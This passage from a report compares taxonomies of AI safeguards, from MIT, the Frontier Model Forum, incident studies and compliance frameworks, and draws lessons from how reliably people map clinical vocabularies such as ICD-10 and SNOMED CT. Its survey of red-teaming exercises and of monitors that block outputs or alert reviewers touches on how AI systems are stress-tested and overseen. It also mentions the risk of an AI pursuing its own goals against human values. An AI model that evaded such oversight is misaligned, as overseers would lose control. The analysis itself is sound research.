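Saeri and colleagues found that some terms already lacked a stable meaning. All 13 documents had at least one item under risk management, but they differed on what it covered. The definitions typically included identifying, evaluating and reducing risks. Some, such as NIST's, also emphasized rules, procedures and culture, and others emphasized monitoring AI systems in use. In a 2023 survey of experts, 26% answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the highest share for any practice.

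Grouping 125 items under "risk management" didn't settle what the term means. The researchers acknowledge that this subcategory overlaps with safety decision frameworks, risk disclosure and post-deployment monitoring, and that their method may reproduce the confusion in the documents.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is more precise about a related term. It uses "risk mitigation" for measures that make harm less likely or less severe. A two-sentence footnote distinguishes this from "risk treatment", the broader term in the international standard ISO 31000, which also includes transferring a risk to someone else or accepting it. For example, a company that insures itself against lawsuits has treated a risk without making anyone safer. The footnote gives the same information as a typed link marked "narrower".

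The meaning of red teaming varies even more. The US military used "red team" in the 1960s for people who modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union, and computer security specialists later adopted the term for modelling an attacker. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six early exercises on AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. The exercises differed in almost every respect:

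- **Purpose.** Some looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security, and others for "harmful" behaviour in general.
- **People.** The attackers were chosen experts, crowdworkers or members of the public, or other language models.
- **Access.** Crowdworkers had limited time and used the model through an ordinary interface. Experts had fewer limits, and some received versions without safety guardrails.
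- **Reporting.** Only three of the six led to published examples of harmful behaviour. One of those released all 38,961 attacks.

These differences affect what an exercise can find. Feffer and colleagues report that some testers with limited time kept attacking the same areas because harmful answers were easy to get there, so risks that were harder to trigger could go untested. A company's statement that it "red-teamed" its model could describe a month of work by virologists or an afternoon in which volunteers typed insults.

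Later authors still disagree about what "red teaming" means. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes Microsoft's experience, defines it as imitating real attacks on a complete system, in contrast to benchmarks that test the model alone. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as a critical-thinking exercise about whether a proposed solution is sound, and argues that AI developers have reduced it to a search for technical flaws in models. The MIT taxonomy puts red teaming under testing and auditing, alongside penetration testing and bug bounties. That placement is reasonable, but it doesn't tell a reader which kind of red teaming a company did.

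### Nine safeguards for alignment

Only nine of the 831 safeguards fell under model alignment, and those nine came from five documents. This subcategory covers training methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's preferences between answers guide the training. The safety training that developers describe in their frameworks would also belong here. Environmental impact management has 11 items, so a reader who took the counts as representative of the field might conclude that developers put about equal effort into both.

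The choice of documents is a more likely explanation. Governments, standards bodies and research groups wrote them largely as advice on how organizations should behave. Such a document might contain one item on aligning the model and dozens on committees, audits and disclosure. Saeri and colleagues warn that the number of items in a subcategory doesn't necessarily reflect its importance or how many organizations use it. The count of nine reflects how advice is divided up in these 13 documents and provides almost no evidence about what developers do. Extracting safeguards from the developers' own frameworks would show directly how much the proportions change.

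### The Frontier Model Forum's five families

Alignment is much more prominent in a scheme that starts from developers' own practices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, groups safeguards into five families by how they reduce risk.

- Capability limitation keeps dangerous knowledge or skills out of a model. Developers can filter the training data, or try to remove knowledge afterwards by "unlearning".
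- Behavioural alignment trains a model to refuse harmful requests and to keep to appropriate goals when it works alone.
- Detection and intervention covers tools that examine prompts, answers, written reasoning or the model's internal activity, together with the responses to what they find. The response may be to block an answer, end a session or alert a human reviewer.
- Access control limits who can use a model and what the model can do to other systems.
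- Supporting ecosystem measures help other people defend themselves, for example by sharing information about threats or supporting better screening of DNA orders.

The Forum deliberately leaves out organizational security, risk governance and safety culture, so much of MIT's governance category, which makes up 30% of the database, has no counterpart in the five families. Neither scheme includes safety culture, because the Forum excluded it from the start and Saeri and colleagues couldn't turn it into discrete actions.

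The next table places six techniques in both schemes, using the examples that each gives for its categories.

| Technique | MIT subcategory | Frontier Model Forum family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output classifiers | Model safety engineering or content safety controls | Detection and intervention |
| Unlearning | Model safety engineering | Capability limitation |
| Filtering of training data | Data governance | Capability limitation |
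| RLHF | Model alignment | Behavioural alignment |
| Staged deployment | Staged deployment | Access control |
| Red teaming | Testing and auditing | None; a way to test other safeguards |

Only RLHF appears under similar headings in the MIT and Forum taxonomies. Unlearning and output classifiers can share a subcategory in MIT's, but the Forum puts them in different families because unlearning changes what a model knows, while a classifier checks what it produces. This difference matters if someone steals the model, because the stolen copy keeps the effects of unlearning but lacks the classifier. Even so, the Forum cautions that further training on a small dataset may restore the knowledge.

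The Forum groups unlearning with the filtering of training data because both aim to leave the model without dangerous knowledge. MIT's taxonomy puts them in different top-level categories, with filtering under data governance alongside privacy and legal compliance.

In Euzenat's terms, model safety engineering and capability limitation overlap. Both contain unlearning, but only the first contains output filters and only the second contains training-data filtering, so translating the headings is not enough to convert a table from one scheme to the other. Anyone converting the table would have to go back to the individual safeguards. The MIT database makes this possible because it links each item to its source.

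Each scheme also keeps a distinction that the other loses. The Forum's detection and intervention family groups real-time blocking with later monitoring, while the MIT taxonomy puts filters under technical safeguards and "automated misuse detection" under post-deployment monitoring. But the Forum's families separate a model that lacks dangerous knowledge from one with a filter around it, and MIT's model safety engineering category doesn't.

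Taxonomies differ on whether red teaming is itself a safeguard. Finding a weakness lowers the risk only if somebody fixes it. The Forum treats red teaming as a way to assess whether safeguards work, so a developer that adds a red team has better evidence about its protections but no additional protection. In the MIT database, the same red team would count as an additional safeguard.

### What companies do after something goes wrong

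Saeri and colleagues collected recommendations, and the Forum described practices that its members use or are researching. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses to real incidents. They gathered 9,705 news articles from three databases of AI failures and harms and used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract the responses, which it found in 6,893 articles. The model then drafted categories from batches of 2,000 incidents, and the researchers compared these drafts with the MIT taxonomy by hand.

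Responses that didn't match became nine new subcategories. Two of them, incident investigation and training and supportive measures, went into existing MIT categories. The other seven formed four new categories:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing a launch
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
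- avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility

The paper describes this as a 67% increase in coverage, which is easy to misread. GPT-5-mini could assign up to five labels to each text. It assigned 23,994 in total, 9,629 for new subcategories and 14,365 for old ones, and the 67% is 9,629 divided by 14,365. New subcategories received 40% of all labels, and the number of subcategories rose by 39%, from 23 to 32.

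The quality of the labels is also hard to judge. The researchers reviewed 300 texts and revised their instructions to the model until they were satisfied, but they did not publish an error rate or a measure of agreement between coders. They found that revising the instructions changed each category's share of the labels by only 1–3%. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because many individual texts could move between categories while the shares stayed the same.

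A bigger problem is that the extension changes what the taxonomy covers. Saeri and colleagues admitted an item only if it reduced the likelihood or impact of a risk. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that denial is meant to limit liability and doesn't directly reduce the harm, so it would fail that test. Some of the extracted responses would fail it too. The model extracted nine actions from an article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids. They include the removal of more than 50 channels, which is a safeguard, but also an apology and YouTube's statement that it acts quickly when it finds such content, neither of which is a safeguard.

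Some of the additions may also duplicate existing subcategories. For example, taking a chatbot offline after it harms someone could go under the new subcategory "service or model withdrawal" or under MIT's incident response and recovery, which already includes "emergency shutdown/rollback procedures".

The incident data still shows safeguards that the original documents leave out. Companies often respond to failures by restricting a product or investigating the cause, and a developer could promise both in its safety framework, so adding these categories helps in comparing developers. Recording lawsuits and denials is useful for studying incidents, but counting them as safeguards in a merged list would give a company credit for being sued.

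### Separate schemes for safety and ethics

All of these schemes try to put everything into one set of categories, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) made two sets in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They collected 1,780 papers on AI safety and 1,775 on AI ethics, and derived a scheme of safeguards for each field. The safety scheme has eight categories with 70 subcategories, and the ethics scheme has nine with 79. One author then labelled each paper from its title and abstract, first with its own field's scheme and then with both schemes combined.

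Having two schemes makes it easier to see when one name covers different purposes. The safety scheme lists machine unlearning under safety control and capability containment, where the purpose is to remove unsafe information or behaviour. The ethics scheme lists it under data governance and privacy. A developer that deletes a customer's personal details from a model and one that deletes instructions for making a nerve agent may both say that they use unlearning. The methods may be similar, but deleting personal details provides no protection against chemical weapons. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list unlearning among the methods exclusive to AI safety, but later include it among those that both AI safety and AI ethics study.

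The ethics scheme lists constitutional AI, which trains models on written principles, under normative and moral reasoning, while the safety scheme lists a close equivalent under reward modelling and learning. The first heading is about which principles a model should follow, and the second is about how to train it to follow them.

The sources again determine what the categories can describe. The safety scheme has nine subcategories for reward modelling and learning, which MIT covers mainly with one subcategory for model alignment. The most common safeguard label in the ethics scheme is "understanding sources of bias", with 453 uses, yet none of MIT's 23 subcategories is named for bias or fairness. Neither research scheme has a subcategory named for staged deployment or for filtering prompts and answers. Developers rely on both safeguards, so a taxonomy drawn from research papers would be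 poor for comparing their safety frameworks.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that they did not check their safeguard labels against anyone else's independent judgment. The kappas of 0.68 and 0.62 in their paper are for a different task, in which the researchers and a language model scored 272 papers on how far each engages with the other field and integrates its ideas. Those kappas were 0.48 and 0.38 before the researchers read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. The lower figures are the better guide to how well independent coders would agree on that task, and there are no equivalent figures for the safeguard labels.

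### A scheme built for compliance

Companies that must comply with several laws and standards have a practical reason to merge safeguards, because they can then carry out a check once and reuse the evidence instead of repeating the check under different names. *UGAF-ITS* (2026) describes the usual solution as a compact library of controls (the compliance profession's word for safeguards), each mapped to several sets of rules.

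The Unified Control Framework, which Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman of Credo AI published in 2025, is a scheme of this kind. According to *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026), it has 42 controls and 50 risk scenarios, and its creators checked it against Colorado's AI Act. Unlike the MIT taxonomy, it also connects controls to risks. Control 37, for example, a system for validating a model's alignment, corresponds to the risk that an AI pursues its own goals against human values.

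The Unified Control Framework was one of the 13 documents behind the MIT taxonomy, and four of its 42 controls (nearly 10%) were among the leftovers, compared with 2% for the whole database. The four cover integrating AI systems, maintaining them, making them scalable and training staff. A compliance department has good reason to want all of these, but they are less directly connected to reducing harm. The two schemes probably differ here because they serve different purposes.

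A control that matches a legal requirement may still exist only on paper. *The Authority Resolution Framework* points out that the Unified Control Framework can't verify whether the person responsible for a control actually carries it out, a limitation its creators acknowledge. The other taxonomies here have the same limitation because they all sort descriptions of safeguards.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) proposes a compliance taxonomy that merges less. It covers the EU's AI Act, NIST's risk management framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. Each unified control links to the original clause, so a reader can check what the source required. The taxonomy also records the risk assessment under each instrument separately. If the AI Act classifies a system as high-risk but a company's own measurements suggest the danger is small, the taxonomy keeps both results.

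## How reliably do people map one clinical vocabulary to another?

Neither Saeri and colleagues nor the researchers who extended their taxonomy reported how often two people would file the same safeguard under the same heading. Medical researchers have measured this kind of agreement for clinical terms. In the studies below, people working independently chose the same target for 35% to 83% of terms, and much of the disagreement came from the vocabularies themselves.

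### Three vocabularies

ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, which countries use mainly for statistics and for paying hospitals. SNOMED CT is a much larger terminology, with more than 350,000 concepts, for recording the details of a patient's care. Read codes are an older British vocabulary that family doctors (GPs) started using in 1985 and began replacing with SNOMED CT in 2018.

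A hospital may want the detail of SNOMED CT in its patient records and the simpler categories of ICD-10 in its statistics, and a mapping lets it have both without coding everything twice. Researchers also need mappings to follow patients from one institution to another. UK Biobank, a research database of half a million volunteers, has hospital diagnoses in ICD codes and GP records in Read codes, so anyone who searches only one vocabulary will miss patients (Stroganov, Fedarovich and colleagues, *Mapping of UK Biobank clinical codes*, 2022).

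### Two coders and 972 categories

*Mapping the categories of the Swedish primary health care version of ICD-10* (Vikström, Skånér et al., 2007) tested how far written rules could bring two coders, a primary care physician and a specialist in health information, into agreement. For each of the 972 categories in a shortened ICD-10 used in Swedish primary care, the coders independently looked for the closest single concept in SNOMED CT. They worked through the categories in three random sets, comparing answers and agreeing on new rules between sets.

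Vikström and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. Some were human errors, such as overlooking the word "acute", and the rest came from difficulties in the vocabularies.

| Round | Categories | Same concept chosen | Disagreements from human error | Disagreements from the vocabularies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 323 | 223 (69%) | 14 | 86 |
| 2 | 326 | 254 (78%) | 11 | 61 |
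| 3 | 323 | 269 (83%) | 3 | 51 |

The coders began with two rules. The first was to compare meanings rather than wording, by looking at a concept's neighbours as well as its name. The second was to avoid SNOMED CT concepts marked "limited", which rest on administrative definitions. Many of these had exactly the same names as ICD-10 categories, so a coder who matched names would have chosen them.

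The coders later added rules for choices that kept coming up. SNOMED CT lists malignant lymphoma both as a disorder and as an abnormality of tissue, and the coders agreed to prefer disorders. If a category named two organs and SNOMED CT had no single concept covering both, they used the first, so "other disorders of kidney and ureter" became "disorder of kidney". This rule can increase agreement without making the mapping more accurate, because both coders leave out the ureter.

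Agreement rose significantly between the first and second rounds. The coders introduced several rules at once and were also gaining practice, so it is unclear from the trial which rule helped most or how much of the improvement came from practice.

The rise in agreement from 78% to 83% narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). That is only weak evidence that rules had stopped helping, but the causes of the remaining disagreements suggest that general rules could fix few of them. Only 3 of the 54 disagreements in the last round were human errors, and correcting them would have raised agreement to 84%. The others arose because a category was unclear or because SNOMED CT offered several nearly identical concepts. For "ischaemic chest pain", one coder chose "ischemic chest pain" and the other chose "angina". A rule about lymphoma doesn't settle that choice, because each pair of near-synonyms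 needs its own decision.

Agreement also varied widely with the kind of category. Across all three rounds, the coders agreed on 82% of the categories that corresponded to a single ICD-10 category, but on only 68% of those that combined several. They agreed on just 23% in the chapter about circumstances that affect health or bring people into contact with health services. One category in that chapter, "person consulting for explanation of investigation findings", could refer to the person, the visit or the explanation. Organizational safeguards such as risk committees and disclosure policies are probably more like these categories than like diseases.

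Coders agree less when they start from ordinary clinical writing. Vikström and colleagues cite a study of ophthalmology case reports in which two coders gave identical answers 43% of the time and three coders did so 35% of the time. In a study of parish nurses' notes, agreement was 58% at first, 68% after the coders corrected errors and 93% after they discussed their differences. These coders could settle on a common answer through discussion, but another pair might settle on a different one.

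Developers' safety frameworks are also prose, so we might expect coders to do worse on them than the Swedish coders did. But a taxonomy with 23 subcategories gives coders far fewer wrong choices than SNOMED CT does. It's hard to know which effect is larger without testing coders on the frameworks themselves.

### Translating through a hub

A hub vocabulary saves work, but every translation through it takes two steps. If each step preserved the meaning of 80% of terms, and failures at the two steps were unrelated, only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of terms would keep their meaning through both.

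Stroganov and colleagues measured the loss from mapping real Read codes to ICD-10 through a hub, SNOMED CT. They randomly sampled 1,313 disease-related Read codes from the GP records. Two curators independently mapped each code to ICD-10, and the team resolved their differences to produce a reference alignment.

Even this careful mapping was often inexact. The curators found a precise equivalent in ICD-10-CM, the American edition, for 60.6% of the Read codes. For another 31.4%, they had to choose a more general code. They mapped "jet lag" to "other sleep disorders", and cancer of a rib to cancer of the "ribs, sternum and clavicle". More careful curators would have lost the same detail, because ICD-10-CM had no narrower term.

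The researchers then compared three less laborious routes with the curators' answers.

| Route from Read codes to ICD-10 | Share of codes with problems |
| --- | --- |
| Direct, using published mapping tables | 31% imprecise or incorrect |
| Through SNOMED CT, with the first step done by hand | 48.2% imprecise or missing |
| Through SNOMED CT, with both steps automatic | 65.9% imprecise or missing |

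The direct figure seems to leave out 60 codes whose table entries were missing or incorrect, or that needed a separate vocabulary for tumours. Including them would raise the figure to about 35%, which is fairer to compare with the hub's. The hub still did clearly worse, even when people had done the first step.

The main reason was missing links. SNOMED CT contained 97.8% of the sampled codes from version 3 of the Read vocabulary, but 42% of those codes led to inactive entries, which the curators had to replace. Of the automatically mapped terms, 43.4% had no ICD-10 code. Inactive entries probably explain many of these gaps, because the results were better when curators had chosen the SNOMED CT terms. The comparison isn't exact, because SNOMED CT doesn't contain version 2 of the Read codes, so the automatic route could be tried only on the 790 codes from version 3.

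These results are better evidence that hubs need maintenance than that they should all be avoided, since people can fill in missing links. A hub for AI safeguards would need considerable maintenance. Anthropic replaced both of its thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons within months, so a taxonomy linked to the old definitions would have had the same kind of outdated entries.

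A small taxonomy would also lose information in a way this study doesn't measure. SNOMED CT is more detailed than ICD-10, so translating through it can preserve many distinctions. A heading like "model safety engineering" is too broad to do this.

Filtering links by type reduces the errors but loses some codes. The British mapping tables label each link, for example as exact, as having a more general target or as needing a check. When Stroganov and colleagues kept only links with the more reliable labels, the imprecise share on the direct route fell from 31% to 21%, but they lost a quarter of the codes. When they used the unfiltered links for those codes, the share rose to 27%.

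*Influence of autozygosity on common disease risk across the phenotypic spectrum*, a genetics study that joined GP and hospital records, translated SNOMED codes into ICD-10 only where the mapping was one-to-one. Geneticists with tens of thousands of participants may be able to tolerate some missing diagnoses, but someone comparing a dozen AI developers can't safely leave out a quarter of their safeguards, because readers may take the gaps for missing protections.

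Coders can't map some codes from their names alone. The Read code "other specified hypertensive disease" covers any hypertensive disease the vocabulary doesn't list separately, so a coder has to read the neighbouring codes to know what it includes. A heading such as "other safeguards" would have the same problem, and its meaning would change whenever somebody added a new category alongside it.

### Errors, detail and missing concepts

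When two coders disagree, one may be wrong, or one may have been more specific. Griffon, Kerdelhué and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating alignment quality between iconic language and reference terminologies using similarity metrics*, tried to distinguish these cases using a set of medical icons that help doctors find information quickly. One expert had matched the icons to MeSH, the headings that librarians use to index medical articles, and another had matched them to ICD-10. The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) links MeSH headings and ICD-10 codes that refer to the same disease. If all these mappings were right and equally detailed, a linked heading and code would have the same icon.

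The icons were identical for 65% of 1,606 linked pairs. Agreement was 74.2% where the expert had chosen the MeSH icon by hand, and 60.5% where an automatic process had copied it from a broader heading.

Many of the icons that differed were still similar. For subacute thyroiditis, an inflammation of the thyroid gland, the MeSH icon showed the endocrine system, while the ICD-10 icon showed the thyroid and also marked inflammation. The researchers scored similarity with the Dice coefficient:

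Dice = 2 × components in common ÷ total components in both icons

The MeSH icon had three components and the ICD-10 icon had four, with two in common, so the score is 4/7, or about 0.57. A simple count of agreements would give this pair zero. Pairs in which experts had chosen both icons scored 0.93 on average, so most of those mappings were identical or close.

The two experts then reviewed a random 35 of the mismatches between icons chosen by hand. They attributed 21 (60%) to themselves, 11 to the UMLS link and 3 to the icon language. In most of the 21, neither icon was wrong, but one was less specific. The sample is small, so the 60% has a margin of about plus or minus 16 percentage points, and the experts were judging their own work. Still, they attributed nearly a third of the mismatches to an established link between two vocabularies, which most users would have no reason to check.

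Other disagreements arise because the target vocabulary lacks the concept that a coder needs. In *Expressiveness of an International Semantic Standard for Wound Care* (Hüsers, Przysucha and colleagues, 2021), three nurses mapped 268 items from a German standard for documenting leg ulcers to SNOMED CT. Two assessors then chose the final mappings and recorded how each item related to its target. They found an equal match for 67.2% of the items. Another 9.7% were narrower than the best available concept, 2.2% were broader, and 20.9% had no match.

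The nurses' overall kappa, in a version for more than two coders, was 0.512. It varied widely between parts of the standard.

| Part of the standard | Kappa | Equal match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General medical condition | 0.754 | 83% | 11% |
| Patient demographics | 0.575 | 50% | 35% |
| Wound assessment | 0.568 | 75% | 21% |
| Therapy | 0.367 | 62% | 22% |
| Wound status | 0.366 | 65% | 23% |
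| Diagnostics | 0.280 | 57% | 21% |

Hüsers and colleagues suggest that agreement tends to be lower where SNOMED CT has fewer equal matches. Patient demographics is an exception, with the fewest equal matches but the second-highest kappa. Many of its items concern German insurance, education or professional status. Perhaps the nurses could easily see that SNOMED CT had nothing suitable for these items, but found it harder to agree on a wound term when several SNOMED CT terms came close.

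Better-trained coders would catch slips like the overlooked "acute", but training can't supply a missing concept. SNOMED CT partly solves this with postcoordination, in which a coder builds a concept out of existing ones. For example, it has no ready-made concept for a smear from a leg ulcer, but a coder can combine "microbial smear examination" with "ulcer" and the tissue of the lower leg. The Swedish and German coders used only ready-made concepts, partly because combining them takes more expertise.

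A similar method could work for AI safeguards. A coder could record that a filter is a classifier, that it reads answers and that it blocks them in real time, instead of looking for one heading that covers all three. The taxonomy would then need terms for the parts but not a heading for every combination.

### Techniques for changing behaviour

Health psychology provides a closer precedent for naming safeguards, because psychologists also have to name the methods they design to help people stop smoking, exercise more or practise safer sex. Michie, Richardson and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavior Change Technique Taxonomy (v1) of 93 Hierarchically Clustered Techniques*, describe naming problems much like those in AI. Some researchers use "self-monitoring" for what others call "daily diaries". "Behavioral counseling" can mean educating patients or a mixture of feedback, self-monitoring and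 reinforcement.

Michie and colleagues named the components of programmes rather than whole programmes. They define a behaviour change technique as an "observable, replicable, and irreducible component" designed to alter the processes behind a behaviour. Setting a goal and giving feedback are two examples.

The team began with 124 techniques from six earlier classifications and removed many duplicates. Fourteen experts judged whether each remaining technique had a potentially active ingredient and was distinct from the others. In a second round, they rated the clarity and precision of the definitions that still needed work. After comments from an advisory board, two rounds of trial coding and more editing, the list had 93 techniques. Eighteen experts sorted the techniques by similarity, and a statistical analysis of their groupings produced 16 groups.

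Removing duplicates was risky because some techniques overlapped only in that one was a broader version of another. For example, keeping the broad technique "consequences" and deleting whatever overlapped with it would have removed "reward", which is more informative.

To test the list, members of the study team worked in pairs to code 85 programme descriptions, marking each technique as present or absent. Only 26 techniques came up often enough to test, and another 62 were too rare. Of the 26, 23 reached an adjusted kappa of 0.60 or more, while "instruction on how to perform the behavior" reached only 0.38.

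When a technique is rare, it is easier to get a high adjusted kappa than a high Cohen's kappa. With two possible answers, the adjusted kappa equals 2 × agreement − 1, so a score of 0.60 means the coders gave the same answer for 80% of descriptions, and most of those answers may be "absent". If two coders each find a technique in 10 of 100 descriptions, with only 5 in common, their adjusted kappa is 0.80 but their Cohen's kappa is about 0.44.

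Later results varied by technique. *The impact of social norms interventions on clinical behaviour change*, a review protocol, cites adjusted kappas of 0.76 for "social comparison" and 0.4 for "credible source". Two coders for *A systematic review of behaviour change techniques used in interventions* for breast cancer survivors initially reached a kappa of 0.65, which the review attributes partly to unclear descriptions of the programmes. Vague descriptions would be an even bigger problem for people classifying AI safeguards, since developers often give little more than a safeguard's name.

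Training people to use a taxonomy can bring their coding closer to its developers' without making them much more consistent with one another. In *Applying the behaviour change technique (BCT) taxonomy v1*, Wood, Richardson and colleagues (2014) trained 161 people in one-day workshops or a series of four tutorials, and had them code sample descriptions before and after. Training brought their answers closer to the consensus of experts who had helped to develop the taxonomy, but agreement among the trainees didn't improve significantly. The workshop result was fairly close to significance (p = 0.08), so there may have been a small improvement. The tests covered at most 17 techniques, all of them common.

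### What the successor changed

Corker, Marques and colleagues (2023), in *Behaviour change techniques taxonomy v1*, analysed 282 user comments on the taxonomy. Many were about unclear labels and how techniques differed. "Social support (unspecified)" received the most suggestions, with 11.

Marques, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *The Behaviour Change Technique Ontology*, expanded the 93 techniques into an ontology of 281. They split 19 of the originals into two or more. For example, they divided "Goal setting (behaviour)" into setting a goal for someone and agreeing on a goal with them.

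They also separated what a technique is from what people hope it will do. Draft definitions described each technique as something "that changes behaviour", but the team removed the phrase after reviewers pointed out that techniques don't always work. The team also broke up groups based only on a presumed mechanism, such as habit, because many techniques may work in more than one way. By the same reasoning, a taxonomist would define an AI filter by what it reads and blocks, and treat "prevents misuse" as a claim to test.

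Coding was still reliable with the much longer list. Two researchers who had helped develop the ontology coded 50 papers with an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Two experienced coders who were new to it scored 0.79 on another 50. This suggests that people can apply detailed categories consistently if the definitions are good. But the ontology had 247 techniques when the coding tests began, and the team added 34 more and changed 73 labels after the tests, so the scores don't fully apply to the published version.

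Not all researchers have moved to the new ontology. *Applications of the Behavior Change Wheel in promoting physical activity*, a review of programmes for children and adolescents, includes studies that used the ontology, the 2013 taxonomy, and an even older list called CALO-RE. To compare them, the review lists techniques by their 2013 numbers, even for a 2025 study that used the ontology. *Linking behaviour change techniques to mechanisms of action* addresses the related problem of using the ontology with a tool that researchers built for the 2013 taxonomy.

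## What happens to results when a mapping is wrong or too coarse?

People who map the same terms independently often choose different targets, so any large mapping will contain some wrong or imprecise links. Giving type 1 and type 2 diabetes the same code, for example, does not affect a count of people with diabetes, but it makes comparing the two types impossible. When medical researchers traced the effects of mapping errors on scores, patient groups and disease trends, they found that some errors changed nothing, but one made a rare disease look about 400 times as common as it was.

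### The Charlson index

The Charlson Comorbidity Index adds up points for 17 conditions a patient may already have, such as dementia, kidney disease and cancer, to predict which hospital patients will die within a year. Researchers who calculate it from insurance records need a list of the diagnosis codes that count towards each condition, and many use the ICD code lists that Quan and colleagues published in 2005.

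Fortin, Reps and Ryan (2022), in *Adaptation and validation of a coding algorithm for the Charlson Comorbidity Index*, translated these lists into SNOMED CT in three steps:

1. They mapped every ICD code on the lists to SNOMED CT.
2. They mapped the resulting SNOMED CT codes back to ICD and compared the result with the original lists.
3. Clinical experts examined each SNOMED CT code behind a discrepancy and decided whether to keep it.

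Of the 5,343 ICD codes in either version, 695 (13%) were in only one. In 560 of these cases (80.6%), several ICD codes shared one SNOMED CT code. Another 123 codes were obsolete and had no link to SNOMED CT, and the other 12 had links that weren't specific enough.

A shared code causes a discrepancy for diabetic kidney disease. Fifteen ICD codes map to the SNOMED CT code for "disorder of kidney due to diabetes mellitus", but only seven of them were on the original list for diabetes with chronic complications.

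| ICD codes | Cause of the kidney disease | On the original list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 250.4 and its subdivisions | Diabetes | Yes |
| E13.2 and its subdivisions | Other specified diabetes | Yes |
| 249.4 and its subdivisions | Secondary diabetes | No |
| E09.2 and its subdivisions | Diabetes caused by a drug or chemical | No |

Suppose a medicine gives someone diabetes, which then damages their kidneys. The ICD list excludes this patient's code, E09.2, but the SNOMED CT list includes it. A rule written only in SNOMED CT codes can't include 250.4 and exclude E09.2, because both map to the same SNOMED CT code.

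The experts classed 422 of the 560 codes, including these, as noise. They judged the other 138 to be relevant conditions that the original lists had missed. For example, the SNOMED CT code for "cerebral infarction" brought in migraine with a stroke, which the original list for strokes and related diseases had left out. Telling noise from improvement is partly a matter of judgment. A patient with drug-induced diabetes and damaged kidneys is presumably quite ill too, so including that patient may not make the score worse.

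Fortin and colleagues then applied both versions to hospital patients in two US insurance databases, about 1.1 million from 2013 and 1.6 million from 2018. The table shows what changed when they used SNOMED CT instead of ICD.

| Measure | Medicaid, 2013 | Private insurance, 2013 | Medicaid, 2018 | Private insurance, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean score | 3.60 to 3.75 | 3.51 to 3.63 | 3.91 to 4.04 | 4.43 to 4.55 |
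| Patients with diabetes and chronic complications | +23% | +16% | +11% | +10% |
| Patients with dementia | +37% | +40% | +4% | +2% |

The mean score rose by at most 0.15 points, which is small compared with its standard deviation of nearly 4. The score also predicted deaths about equally well in both versions. Each condition is one of 17, and the extra dementia patients in 2013 were less than 3% of all patients, so even a large change in one count had little effect on the average.

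The difference would have been much larger for anyone counting dementia patients. Four extra ICD-9 codes caused the 2013 increase, and the experts considered all four relevant. Fortin and colleagues report no significant difference for dementia because the change was below their cutoff for an imbalance between versions. That cutoff may be reasonable for describing a group of patients, but a 37% increase would surely matter to a hospital planning dementia care.

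The number of discrepant codes is therefore a poor predictor of how much the results change. Four codes changed the dementia count by more than a third, while 120 obsolete cancer codes had no effect because none of them appeared in any patient's record.

### Patient groups before and after mapping

The experts' review seems to have mattered, because an earlier SNOMED CT version of the index agreed much less well with the ICD lists. For several conditions, including kidney disease and cancer, that version counted more than 5% of all patients as having the condition when the ICD lists did not.

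In *Effect of vocabulary mapping for conditions on phenotype cohorts*, Hripcsak, Levine and colleagues (2018) directly compared translations by hand and by software. They followed the methods of OHDSI, an international network that translates health records into shared vocabularies so that researchers can run the same study in many places. They took nine lists of ICD-9 codes for selecting patients with conditions such as appendicitis or heart failure, and translated both the lists and the records of a New York hospital system into SNOMED CT. They calculated the error rate by dividing the number of patients wrongly included or missed by the number who belonged in the group.

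Lists that the researchers translated by hand had error rates of at most 0.26%. Most automatic translations had error rates below 10%, but one for rheumatoid arthritis added 25,151 patients to a group that should have had 9,793. The method used for that translation included every term beneath the matched ones in SNOMED CT's hierarchy.

The code list for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) shows how human judgment can reduce the errors caused by a shared code. The list included the ICD-9 code 314.0, for attention deficit disorder in childhood, but not 314.00, for cases without hyperactivity. Both map to the same SNOMED CT code. In the ICD-9 records, the automatic translations kept this shared code and wrongly added 1,362 patients to a group of 14,399. The researchers dropped the shared code because they knew doctors couldn't bill for 314.0 and so would rarely have recorded it.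 They lost only 19 patients by doing so.

Some translations worked perfectly. For acute appendicitis, a single SNOMED CT code and the terms beneath it found exactly the right patients. Hripcsak and colleagues suggest two reasons why errors were rare even where codes matched less well. Common codes may match better than rare ones, and many patients have several relevant codes, so losing one doesn't necessarily remove them from the group.

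Diabetic coma fits the second explanation. SNOMED CT gives comas from type 1 and type 2 diabetes the same code, but the translated list missed only 23 of 27,861 type 1 patients, presumably because most had other type 1 codes. A study comparing comas in the two types would have lost the distinction between them.

These errors are small compared with those already in medical records. Hripcsak and colleagues cite an estimate that 14% of diagnosis codes are wrong before anyone maps them. They also cite a study by Reich and colleagues in which mapping changed the patient groups but had minimal effect on the results of studies linking drugs to outcomes.

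Good translations, though, took an hour to two days per list. The same researchers decided which patients belonged in each group, so the 0.26% may be somewhat optimistic. Comparisons of AI developers have little of this redundancy. With a dozen companies, miscoding a safeguard for one company changes the share counted as having it by about 8 percentage points.

### The 2015 change in American diagnosis codes

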